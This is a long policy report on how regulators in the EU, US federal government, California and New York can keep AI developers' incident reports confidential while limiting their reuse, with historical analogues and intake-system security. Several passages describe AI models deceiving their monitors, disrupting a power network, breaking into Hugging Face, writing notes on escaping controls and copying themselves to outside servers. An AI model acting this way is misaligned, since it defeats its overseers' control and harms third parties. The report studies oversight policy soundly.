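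The Commission has used such presumptions more widely than the courts have approved, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. In December 2024 the Commission adopted a list of files presumed to be closed, including those from proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Privacy International is a campaign group with its own dispute with the Commission over access to merger files, but the European Ombudsman has criticised the same practice. In 2023 a journalist asked for the social media platform X's report on the risks of its service, and the Commission refused without assessing the report individually. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found this to be maladministration, but by then the journalist had waited more than two and a half years.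 The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release anything.

The European Ombudsman's criticism of the refusal applies only partly to AI incident reports. Its main reason was that platforms must publish their risk reports, so they cannot expect everything in them to stay secret. The AI Act does not require developers to publish incident reports, which makes a presumption of harm easier to defend. But the Ombudsman also rejected the Commission's claim that public scrutiny of risky services is only a private interest. If an AI incident caused serious harm, a court could decide that the public interest outweighed the developer's. The AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so the EU courts have had little chance to settle the question.

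A rival's lawyers can also get to read A's documents if the Commission formally accuses the rival, B, of breaking the AI Act, because B then has a right to see the evidence. Under the European Commission's rules, a limited number of B's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, including anything that came from A. They may not tell B what they read, or use it for anything except that case and related proceedings under the Act. If they take a job with B or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document because the likely harm to A outweighs B's need for it. A developer that volunteers a document for the proceedings agrees to this kind of access, so it should ask what will go into the file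 before it helps with a case against a rival.

### US federal law

Federal agencies must release records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is confidential and came from outside the federal government. Until 2019, if an agency had compelled a firm to supply information, most courts required the agency to show that disclosing it would probably cause the firm substantial competitive harm.

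The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is essential. An agency should therefore give AI developers a written assurance before receiving their data, and developers should mark what they consider confidential. A developer that has already described its method at a conference can't claim to have kept it private.

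Exemption 4 still has limits. An agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016 it has been able to withhold information only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about how much harm this requires for business information. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the information must also be commercial in itself, so it isn't enough that its release would embarrass a business or cost it money. A description of how a model injured someone might fail that test, even if the training method that caused the injury would pass.

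FOIA exemptions allow agencies to withhold documents but don't forbid them to release any. Most of that prohibition comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act's main weakness is that it generally doesn't cover state officials or independent evaluators such as METR. The Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that firms cannot sue under the Act, although they can ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing their data. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify firms before releasing information marked as confidential, so that firms can challenge the release.

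A firm that loses a secret this way may be able to claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without paying. Monsanto had sent the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides over many years, during which the law changed. Whether it could claim compensation for a set of data depended on what the law promised when the agency received it.

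| Date of submission | What the law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data the firm marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Rules stating in advance how the agency could use and release data | No |

The Trade Secrets Act was already in force in the earliest period, but the Court did not regard it as a promise to Monsanto. A regulator that may later need to share or publish data should therefore write those exceptions into the rules before collecting any. California's law names the bodies to which officials may pass an incident report, so A could hardly argue that it expected the report never to leave the state office. But advance notice does not justify every disclosure. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that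 made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists and let the state publish them. Even when a company is owed compensation, it comes after rivals have read the secret, and the Court in *Monsanto* would not block disclosure while a claim for compensation was available.

### What courts can still obtain

Someone who is suing a developer can get more information than a member of the public can. During discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other that are relevant and proportionate to the case. They can also subpoena documents from outsiders, including regulators and evaluators. Federal courts do not accept a FOIA exemption as a sufficient reason to refuse, and California's records act does not change litigants' rights.

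Litigants can usually get the data most easily from the developer, because it keeps the originals. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 78 do not stop a US court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copies. In November 2025, for example, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but the judge found that removing those details, together with an existing protective order, gave users enough protection. A protective order restricts who may read the evidence and what they may do with it. The strictest orders usually let only the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts read it. C could get such an order for its dataset records, but the other side's lawyers would still read them.

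The regulator's copy is harder for a litigant to get. A federal agency can forbid its employees to produce documents without permission, and a litigant who is refused then has to challenge that decision. In California, officials can claim a privilege for information they acquired in confidence. The privilege is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. A judge would probably do this for incident reports under SB 53, which exempts them from public requests but doesn't forbid their disclosure. METR would have less protection than a federal or California agency. It could object only on ordinary grounds, for example that complying with a subpoena would be too burdensome or would reveal trade secrets without good reason.

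If A gives a regulator its lawyers' analysis of an incident, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question would hold that A has given up its right to withhold the analysis from people suing A. Congress made an exception for banks, which can show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. Neither California nor New York provides a similar exception for AI developers. Without one, A will probably send the facts but withhold its lawyers' explanation of them, which may be what the regulator most needs.

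Congress has given census data stronger protection. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain copies that a paper company had kept of its census returns, even though the Census Bureau was not allowed to release the originals. Congress changed the law the next year to make the copies immune from legal process too. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Court confirmed that the Bureau's confidential data could not be obtained through FOIA requests or discovery.

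The same immunity would be too broad for AI incidents. A census return usually describes a business that has harmed nobody, but an incident report may be an injured person's best evidence. A better law would protect only what a developer writes for the regulator, such as its explanation of the root cause. The underlying logs, messages and test results would stay available to courts under protective orders. Developers could then write frankly to the regulator, but they could not keep existing evidence from courts by submitting it.

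European courts generally order parties to produce less evidence than American courts do, but this is changing for harmful products. A new directive will let an injured person with a plausible claim ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, though the court must protect trade secrets. Member states must apply the directive to new products, including software, from 9 December 2026.

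### What a contract can do

Where no statute applies, a receiving body such as METR has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. A useful agreement specifies which information is confidential, who may see it, what they may use it for, and when they must return or destroy it. For trade secrets, the duty of confidentiality should not expire after a fixed number of years, because a court could take an expiry date as a sign that the owner no longer meant to protect the secrets.

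An agreement should also require the evaluator to hand over only what the law demands and to notify the developer promptly of any subpoena, so that the developer has time to ask a judge for a protective order. The agreement cannot cancel the subpoena, because two parties cannot remove a court's power over evidence by contract. SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state Attorney General or a federal authority.

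A contract also gives the developer limited protection once a secret has leaked. If an evaluator with $10 million in the bank leaks a training method worth $1 billion, the developer can recover at most 1% of its loss from the evaluator, though insurance might cover somewhat more. A court can order the evaluator to stop disclosing the method, but any rival that has already learned it will still know it. For the most valuable secrets, the developer is better off letting the evaluator inspect the material without taking a copy.

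Public institutes can protect developers' data by combining contracts with statutes. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it has to answer freedom of information requests whatever its agreements with developers contain. British law exempts information supplied by an outside party if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the party could sue over, and a written agreement makes such a breach much easier to prove. In the United States, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research agreement with a developer. A statute then forbids the government to disclose trade secrets that the developer supplies under the agreement, which gives more certainty than Exemption 4 alone.

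### One incident report under four sets of rules

On Monday 1 March 2027, developer A discovers that one of its models deceived A's monitoring system and disrupted a German power company's control network for six hours. A sells the model in Europe, but the incident happened while A was using it internally. Nobody was hurt. A writes two pages of facts and four pages explaining the flaw in its monitoring and the training method that probably caused the deception.

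A's first report is due on 3 March under the EU's Code of Practice. New York allows 72 hours, until 4 March, and California's deadline is 16 March. Both states ask only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A can therefore send the states the two pages and send the four pages only to the AI Office, which will want to know the root cause.

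A federal agency might also receive the report, either from A or from California. Under SB 53, California officials can designate an equivalent federal reporting rule that developers may follow instead of reporting to the state. A could then send the report only to the federal agency, and FOIA would govern public access to it. New York could also accept a federal rule, but it would still require a copy.

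| Rules | Someone who files a records request | Someone suing A | Other possible readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing, unless officials choose to release it | A's copy; perhaps the state's, if a judge decides the need outweighs the secrecy | Emergency Services staff who need to know; officials to whom the state forwards it |
| New York | Nothing, unless officials choose to release it | A's copy; perhaps the office's | Staff the office authorises; other government bodies that receive it |
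| EU | Probably nothing during an investigation; perhaps an edited version later | A's copy, through a US court or, more narrowly, a European one | AI Office staff and appointed experts; a rival's outside lawyers, if the report is evidence against that rival |
| US federal | Probably the basic facts, but not the training method | A's copy; the agency's only with its permission or after a court challenge | Officials who handle the report |

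B's best legal chance of getting A's training method is probably to be accused by the European Commission in a case that uses A's report as evidence, and even then only B's outside advisers would see it. A journalist would do better to ask a federal agency for the basic facts than to ask California for the whole report. The power company has the strongest position, because it can sue A and demand all six pages and the underlying logs from A itself. A should therefore keep the facts and the technical explanation in separate documents from the start, so that a judge can give the power company the facts and restrict the explanation to its outside experts.

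## Limiting reuse by enforcers, other agencies and other governments

The exemptions that keep A's incident report from journalists and rivals do not stop the government that receives it from using it against A. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general then told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack, including notes an agent had written for itself about escaping its controls, as Stan reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

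OpenAI made that admission to an enforcer, so nobody broke a promise by using it. But California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and nothing in SB 53 stops the state from using an incident report in the same way. Other developers may therefore want purpose limitation, a rule that data given for one purpose may not be used for another. The complaint also supports such a rule, probably unintentionally. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so even an authority with the power to punish learned few details.

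### Whether the recipient can punish

The EU AI Office can fine developers and the UK's AI Security Institute can't, so a developer risks less by being frank with the Institute. An enforcer can compel a developer to hand over facts that someone can check, but it can't compel an engineer's honest opinion of why a monitoring system failed, because nobody can prove that the engineer left something out. This is a reason to send the facts to an enforcer and the explanation to a body that cannot punish, with a rule on what the two may share.

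Such a rule can be weak or strong. Suppose A tells a safety body that its monitoring failed on 3 May. A weak rule would stop the enforcer from using A's report as evidence, but the enforcer could still order A to hand over its log for 3 May and use that. A strong rule would also stop it from following leads in the report. In 1992 the EU's Court of Justice chose the weaker kind of protection for Spanish banks' answers to the European Commission. Spain's competition authority could not use the answers as evidence, but it could take them into account when deciding whether to open its own case.

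### How NASA came to run an aviation regulator's reporting system

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. That airline warned its own crews, but other airlines never heard about the near miss.

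The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can suspend pilots' licences, opened a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) traces some of the distrust of the FAA to an earlier study of near collisions, because aviation groups believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data in it.

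*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA then turned to the space agency NASA because NASA did research and had no regulatory or enforcement authority. NASA also wanted the reports for its own research on human error. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA accepted some changes, including removing airlines' names from the database.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the current system. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a form with a strip that carries the pilot's name. NASA first screens the form for crimes and accidents. It refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names included. For any other report, NASA may contact the pilot for more detail. It then stamps the strip, returns it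 without keeping a copy, and deletes anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask for these reports, or use them or anything derived from them to punish a pilot.

The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources, such as radar. The pilot can then use the stamped strip to prove they reported within 10 days. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, was the pilot's first in five years, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.

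NASA received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to Billings, who managed the project. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70. By 1997 the system was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), more than five times the first-quarter rate. The FAA wrote in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management. The move to NASA probably explains much of the difference from the FAA's own programme, but the pilots' organisations gave their support at the same time, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

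Originally, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident, even people who had not reported it. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA's head tried to end this immunity in 1979 because it obstructed enforcement, then compromised after the industry protested. Today a pilot has to file a report personally to qualify.

Anonymity would offer less protection in an AI version. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a specialist could probably recognise one of four developers from its training method. Developers would have to rely mostly on the ban on using reports for enforcement.

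### A barrier inside one organisation

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid and penalises utilities that break them. It also runs an information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, where utilities report cyberattacks and warn one another. Utilities feared that a request for help would start an investigation. In 2013 NERC barred the centre's staff from telling NERC's compliance staff, directly or indirectly, about possible violations they came across in their work. Compliance staff can still find the same violation through an audit, and utilities must still meet their legal reporting duties.

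There is little evidence that this barrier increased reporting. Utilities reported no cyber incidents under NERC's mandatory rules for 2015 or 2016, although these reports went to the centre and the barrier was in place. A federal response team handled 59 incidents in the wider energy sector in 2016. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, blamed the definition of a reportable incident, which left out attacks that had not disrupted the grid's operation. In 2018 it ordered NERC to include attempted attacks in the definition. Utilities may therefore have had nothing they were obliged to report, even if they trusted the centre.

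An internal barrier is cheaper than a second agency and keeps scarce experts in one organisation. However, both team heads answer to the same chief executive, who can change the policy that separates them. The invented Office could separate its analysts from its enforcement lawyers this way, but with 40 staff it would struggle to keep either group from hearing what the other was working on.

### Statutes that bar reuse

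Congress went further in 2002 when it created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a programme for data about the security of systems such as power plants and water supplies. A company voluntarily sends the data to the Department of Homeland Security with a statement claiming protection. If the programme office accepts the claim, federal and state agencies cannot release the data under public records laws or use it in regulatory action. If the company submitted the data in good faith, nobody can use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

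Prosecutors can still use the data to investigate a crime, and Congress can see it. An agency can use the same facts if it obtains them independently. The programme doesn't cover information that the law requires a company to submit, so it would probably protect a developer's voluntary account of its data centre's defences but not an incident report required by SB 53.

Companies submitted little data at first, despite the strong protection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 290 submissions by January 2006, about two years after the programme opened. It found that companies needed more assurance about who would see their data and a clearer idea of what they would gain by sharing it.

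The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), also from 2002, is stricter. When an agency collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics, its staff may not use identifiable answers for regulation, law enforcement or any decision about the company that supplied them. They can publish totals, share data with approved researchers who accept the same duties, and disclose an answer for another purpose if the company consents. A deliberate breach can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

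Before CIPSEA, a statistical agency might have to give enforcers data it had promised to keep confidential. In 1991 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the Energy Information Administration, which surveys energy companies, had to give antitrust investigators individual companies' answers.

The evidence that such pledges improve reporting is mixed. In 1995 Eleanor Singer and colleagues reviewed experiments on surveys of individuals and found that promises of confidentiality raised response rates when the questions were sensitive but made little difference otherwise. Operational data is sensitive, which suggests that a pledge would help, though companies may behave differently from individuals. A pledge also can't make up for other reasons not to respond. CIPSEA protects responses to the government's monthly survey of job openings, but the share of employers who respond fell from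 around 60% before the pandemic to about a third.

CIPSEA would suit a survey of how much computing power the industry devotes to safety research, but it would be a poor choice for incident reports. An analyst who learned from B's answers that B's internal model was evading oversight could include B in an industry total but could not tell the official with the power to intervene.

### Passing AI reports to other authorities

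The laws on AI reports put far fewer limits on reuse than these older schemes do. They mostly specify who may receive a report, but not what the recipient may do with it.

| Rules | What officials may pass on | Recipients | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and employees' safety reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks |
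| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | Other government bodies | Officials "may consider" the risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 75 | Information about a general-purpose model that is relevant to a high-risk AI system | A national authority that could not get it from the developer | The recipient must follow Article 78 |
| EU AI Act, Article 78(5) | Confidential information, where necessary | Regulators outside the EU | A confidentiality agreement must guarantee adequate protection |

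The California Legislature came closest to purpose limitation when it left summaries of internal-use assessments off the list of documents that officials may pass on. Officials must consider trade secrets before passing on an incident report, but can still send it. They don't have to tell the developer, record their reasons or ask the recipient to promise anything. The Attorney General may also pass on incident reports and is the only official who can sue for penalties under the law, so California has no intermediary like NASA between the developer and the enforcer.

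The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the office to consider sending incident reports and summaries to the attorney general. The office could use its rulemaking power, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), to require a written statement of purpose before each transfer, a promise from the recipient not to pass the report on, and notice to the developer unless notice would harm an investigation.

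Article 75 of the EU AI Act addresses a common problem, in which a national authority can't get the information it needs from a model's developer. Suppose the authority is investigating a recruitment tool built on A's model, and A won't explain how the model works. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request explaining why it needs the data. An official outside the investigation decides how much to release, and the AI Office has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

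Article 78(5) allows transfers to regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An agreement with only that guarantee would stop a foreign regulator from publishing A's report, but might not stop the regulator from using the report to fine A or giving it to a ministry that funds a competing developer. The EU should therefore make each agreement require secrecy and specify the permitted uses.

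*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The idea has practical appeal because New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator, and other states could learn about dangerous internal models without each passing a reporting law. The RAISE Act also seems to allow it, because the act does not limit "other governmental entities" to those in New York.

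However, New York's exemption would not cover a request made in Ohio. A federal statute solves this problem for some of financial regulators' data by preserving the confidentiality of information they share through NMLS, the national licensing system for mortgage lenders. But that statute was written for officials who oversee mortgages and financial services, and it would not clearly cover a report about an AI model.

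Sharing a report widely also makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 states had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. New York could reduce the risk by sending every state a short warning without technical details, and sending the full report only to states that explain why they need it and can protect it under their own law.

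### Need to know inside a government

A rule that officials may see data only if a current task requires it works well to stop colleagues from looking out of curiosity. In 2025, US officials acting with the president's support tested such a rule. The Privacy Act of 1974 allowed an agency's staff to see personal records only if they needed them for their duties. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team President Trump set up to cut spending and modernise software, sought access to databases at many agencies.

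In March 2025, a federal judge restricted the team's access to data at the Social Security Administration, which holds records on almost every American. The judge found that the agency had not explained why the team needed nearly unlimited access to records that identified people. In June, the Supreme Court let the access resume while the appeal continued. In January 2026, the government told the court that members of the team had shared agency data through an unapproved outside server, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there.

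The need-to-know rule therefore slowed the team for less than three months. It was weak because the agency itself decided who needed the data, and the agency's leaders wanted to grant access. Opponents had to find out about the access, show a court that it harmed them, and win before anyone copied the records.

AI developers could have less legal protection than the people in those databases, because the Privacy Act protects individuals and not companies. They would also have reason to worry about a competitor gaining access, because Elon Musk, who led the effort at first, owns the AI developer xAI. Unions that sued over access to the Labor Department's systems alleged that Musk could gain access to investigations of his own companies and to competitors' trade secrets, but they did not allege that he had done so.

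California's "specific need to know" test would restrain a junior official more than it would the governor's office. A stronger law would require someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge or an independent inspector, to approve any new use. It would also make the official who opens the file personally liable, as CIPSEA does. Access controls can enforce these limits only if the people who run them can refuse orders from their superiors.

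Legislators can suspend or repeal even a strong statute. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A regulator cannot hand over data that it deleted before the law changed.

### A federal review with secret terms

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for reviewing AI models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House later said it would keep the framework secret. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so participation is formally voluntary, but De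 Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks developers probably comply because they would lose more by resisting.

De Mooy asks which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. A developer should also ask what agencies may later do with what they learn. The NSA protects government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so it could have a use for a model's hacking abilities beyond judging whether the model is safe to release. The Commerce Department could use a test result to justify export controls. That summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, though De Mooy does not say that the evidence came from a review.

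Participating developers may know more about the framework than the public does, but a private assurance gives them little to rely on if a later administration wants to reuse the data. As in the Monsanto case, a developer without a published promise will find it harder to claim compensation.

The government has good reason to hide its test questions and some of its methods, but much less reason to hide the list of permitted uses. De Mooy points out that the technical thresholds that trigger export rules have long been public, while the assessment methods have stayed classified. The NSA could likewise publish who may receive a developer's data, for which purposes and for how long. Until it does, developers should get those terms in writing before they hand over a model.

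### When limits on reuse shelter wrongdoing

A firm could use a protected channel to keep evidence from enforcers. Suppose a developer knows that its model has been copying itself to outside servers and that its managers ignored three warnings. It sends all its records of this to a safety body that cannot punish it. If the law protects everything in those records, no enforcer can use that evidence against the developer.

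Santa Clara County, California, tried to withhold a digital map of its land parcels from an open-government group by arguing that it had submitted the map to Homeland Security as critical infrastructure information. In 2009 a state appeals court ruled that the federal protection restricts the agencies that receive such information, not the body that submitted it, so the county had to release its own copy. Under the same rule, an enforcer could still obtain B's original logs and emails.

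The strong version of the rule, which bars the use of leads from the report as well as the report itself, poses the greatest risk to later cases. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran under a promise that prosecutors would not use his testimony, directly or indirectly. A jury convicted North, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because prosecutors had not shown that the televised testimony had left their witnesses unaffected. If an AI developer had the same protection, it could challenge almost any later case by arguing that investigators had learned where to look from its report.

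The older schemes avoid most of this with exceptions. NASA refers crimes and accidents with names attached, and the FAA does not waive penalties for deliberate violations. The critical infrastructure programme gives prosecutors access to submissions and protects only voluntary ones. Several schemes let enforcers use evidence they find independently. For AI, the exceptions should also cover imminent danger and false statements in the report. B in this example would lose its protection because it knew about the danger and did nothing.

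Agencies can also stretch exceptions until they defeat the promise of confidentiality. US tax law keeps returns secret but lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share some information for criminal investigations. In 2025 the IRS used that exception to give immigration authorities tens of thousands of taxpayers' addresses. A federal judge blocked the sharing in November because it was probably unlawful. An exception for "crime" or "national security" should therefore require a named case and a judge's approval, and should not allow bulk transfers.

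Developers will still report less to a body that makes exceptions to immunity than to one that promises complete immunity. That is acceptable if the law also requires them to send the basic facts of every serious incident to an enforcer. The protected channel is then needed only for information that the threat of fines cannot make developers disclose, such as near misses and honest opinions about causes. In California's dispute with OpenAI, this arrangement would have let the state demand the date and consequences of every loss of control and sue over them, while OpenAI's engineers could have told a separate safety body what they thought had gone wrong.

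## Building the intake system and responding to breaches

Laws limiting how officials reuse data do not stop a thief who has an official's password, so a receiving body also needs a system that makes files hard to steal and thefts quick to detect. Suppose the invented Office is entitled to the four pages in which developer A explains how its model deceived A's monitoring. Criminals would want the pages because A has not yet fixed the flaw, and rivals would want them because they also describe a training method.

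### One file's path through the system

A and the Office should agree who may send files before A has anything to send. A names two employees, and the Office gives each a hardware key, a small device that completes a login only on the Office's real website. This keeps A's reports away from impostors, because an employee who lands on a fake site has no usable password to give away. A also signs the file digitally, so the Office can reject forgeries and later prove who sent the file and that nobody has changed it. California's portal takes reports from the public as well as developers, so somebody could file a false incident report in a developer's name. Cal OES calls the portal secure, but its reporting page does not explain how officials verify a sender.

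A's computer encrypts the pages before they leave the building. It creates a random key for this one file, encrypts the pages with it, and then encrypts that key with a public key the Office has set up for A. Anyone can encrypt something with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The Office's internet-facing server therefore passes on a file it can't read. This protects against leaks to outsiders, who can reach that server more easily than any other.

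The Office can't check a locked file for malicious code, so it has to open the file first. It should do this on a machine with no internet connection and no route to the main store, convert the pages to plain images, and wipe the machine afterwards. A may not know that its systems are infected, and without these precautions one bad file from A could give an intruder a way to the other three firms' data. Staff should not use a commercial online scanner, because some of these services share files with their customers. The Office also keeps the locked original, since A's signature matches only that version.

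An official then adds a sensitivity label showing how closely the Office must guard the file, and records the purpose for which A supplied it and a review date. A can propose a label, but the Office should decide, because a firm that marked everything as top secret would slow the analysts down. The system can refuse requests to use the file for a purpose other than the recorded one. Once A has fixed the flaw, the Office can lower the label on the pages about monitoring and keep the higher one for the training method.

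The file now goes into A's compartment, a separate store with its own keys and list of permitted people. The Office locks the file key again under a master key that it uses only for A, so an intruder who obtains B's master key still can't read A's files. The master keys should stay inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. The people who run the module should have no access to the stored files, and those who run the storage should have no control over the module.

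The Office should hold the master key, although some developers would prefer to hold it themselves. Holding the key would protect A from a careless regulator, but it would also let A lock the Office out of the evidence halfway through an investigation. The Office also needs a backup of the key, because if it lost the only copy, it would lose everything A has sent. It can split the backup into five parts, any three of which rebuild the key, and give one part to each of five officials. Two dishonest officials could not then rebuild the key, and the Office could still recover it if any two parts were lost.

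An analyst who needs the pages submits a request that names the task. The head of A's team confirms that the task requires them, a security officer from outside the team confirms that the request came from the analyst, and the analyst then gets access for four hours. This procedure would also put a statutory need-to-know duty into practice. Because access requires two approvals, a single corrupt or deceived employee can't take a file, whether for a rival, a foreign state or another department.

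The analyst reads the pages on a remote screen while the file stays on the server, with copying, printing and email switched off. This prevents readable copies from accumulating in unsecured places. It can't stop someone from photographing the screen, so the Office should show its most sensitive files only in a room where phones are banned.

The system logs every time someone requests access to a file, approves a request or opens a file. It keeps the log on a separate server, where the system's administrators can't edit it. Investigators can use the log to trace a leak. An inspector can use it to look for signs of regulatory capture, such as the Office clearing A of wrongdoing when its analysts had never opened the relevant evidence. A should not see the log until the investigation is over. When the retention period ends, the Office deletes the file by destroying its encryption key.

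### What one stolen account exposes

If all 40 of the Office's staff can open all four firms' files, there are 40 × 4 = 160 permissions, one for each pairing of a person and a firm. If the Office instead assigns four people to each firm and lets two other analysts see all four firms' files, there are 16 + 8 = 24 permissions.

| | Everyone sees everything | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 160 | 24 |
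| Accounts that open no firm's files | 0 | 22 |
| Accounts that open one firm's files | 0 | 16 |
| Accounts that open all four firms' files | 40 | 2 |
| Chance that a random stolen account exposes A | 100% | 15% |
| Average number of firms exposed | 4 | 0.6 |

A capable intruder will target the two analysts who can see every developer's data. The Office needs those analysts to compare developers, but it can approve their access to one compartment at a time, so that a hijacked session exposes only one firm's data. It can also give them separate computers for email, because many intrusions begin with an email.

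The count of permissions is misleading if it leaves out administrators and software. Three administrators who can read every compartment add 12 permissions, raising the count by half, and a backup program with the same access adds another four. Backup software only has to copy encrypted files, so the Office should never let it use the decryption keys.

Timed access reduces the exposure further. If an analyst on A's team has access for four hours a week, the compartment is closed to a thief with that analyst's password about 98% of the time. This would hinder a thief who has to act quickly, but one who can stay in the system for months will wait for the next approval and then see whatever the analyst sees.

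### Four regulators that lost control of firms' data

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the database where companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could send EDGAR a test file to check that their real filing would go through, and some put unpublished earnings in it. In a complaint, the SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker got around the login controls and passed test files to a group of traders. The traders allegedly made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of at least 157 earnings releases between May and October 2016.

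The Justice Department said the hackers stole thousands of test filings. One method it listed was directory traversal, which makes a server return files from outside the folder it is supposed to serve. EDGAR apparently did not check whether the requester was entitled to each file. The companies also had no need to test with real earnings. A receiving body should supply dummy files for testing and delete any real data submitted as a test.

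The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020. According to the EMA, the intruders mainly targeted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines and reached it through a single application. Pfizer and BioNTech confirmed in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that the intruders took documents from the submission for their vaccine. The EMA's updates did not explain how the intruders got in, so outsiders can only guess which control was missing.

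The Pharma Letter reported that some of the stolen material later appeared online, and that the intruders had altered some of the emails in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Somebody could alter A's four pages too, for example by adding a sentence in which the Office agrees to hide the incident. Signatures and fingerprints are the best defence. Without publishing the original, the Office could show that the leaked version doesn't match the fingerprint it recorded on the day the file arrived.

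In January 2024 an intruder got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants used to tell the US government what dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. The tool belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also advises other organizations on cybersecurity. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the intruder installed a program on an Ivanti remote-access device to run commands there, and accessed it several times over two days. The attack relied on zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix, so prompt patching might not have prevented it.

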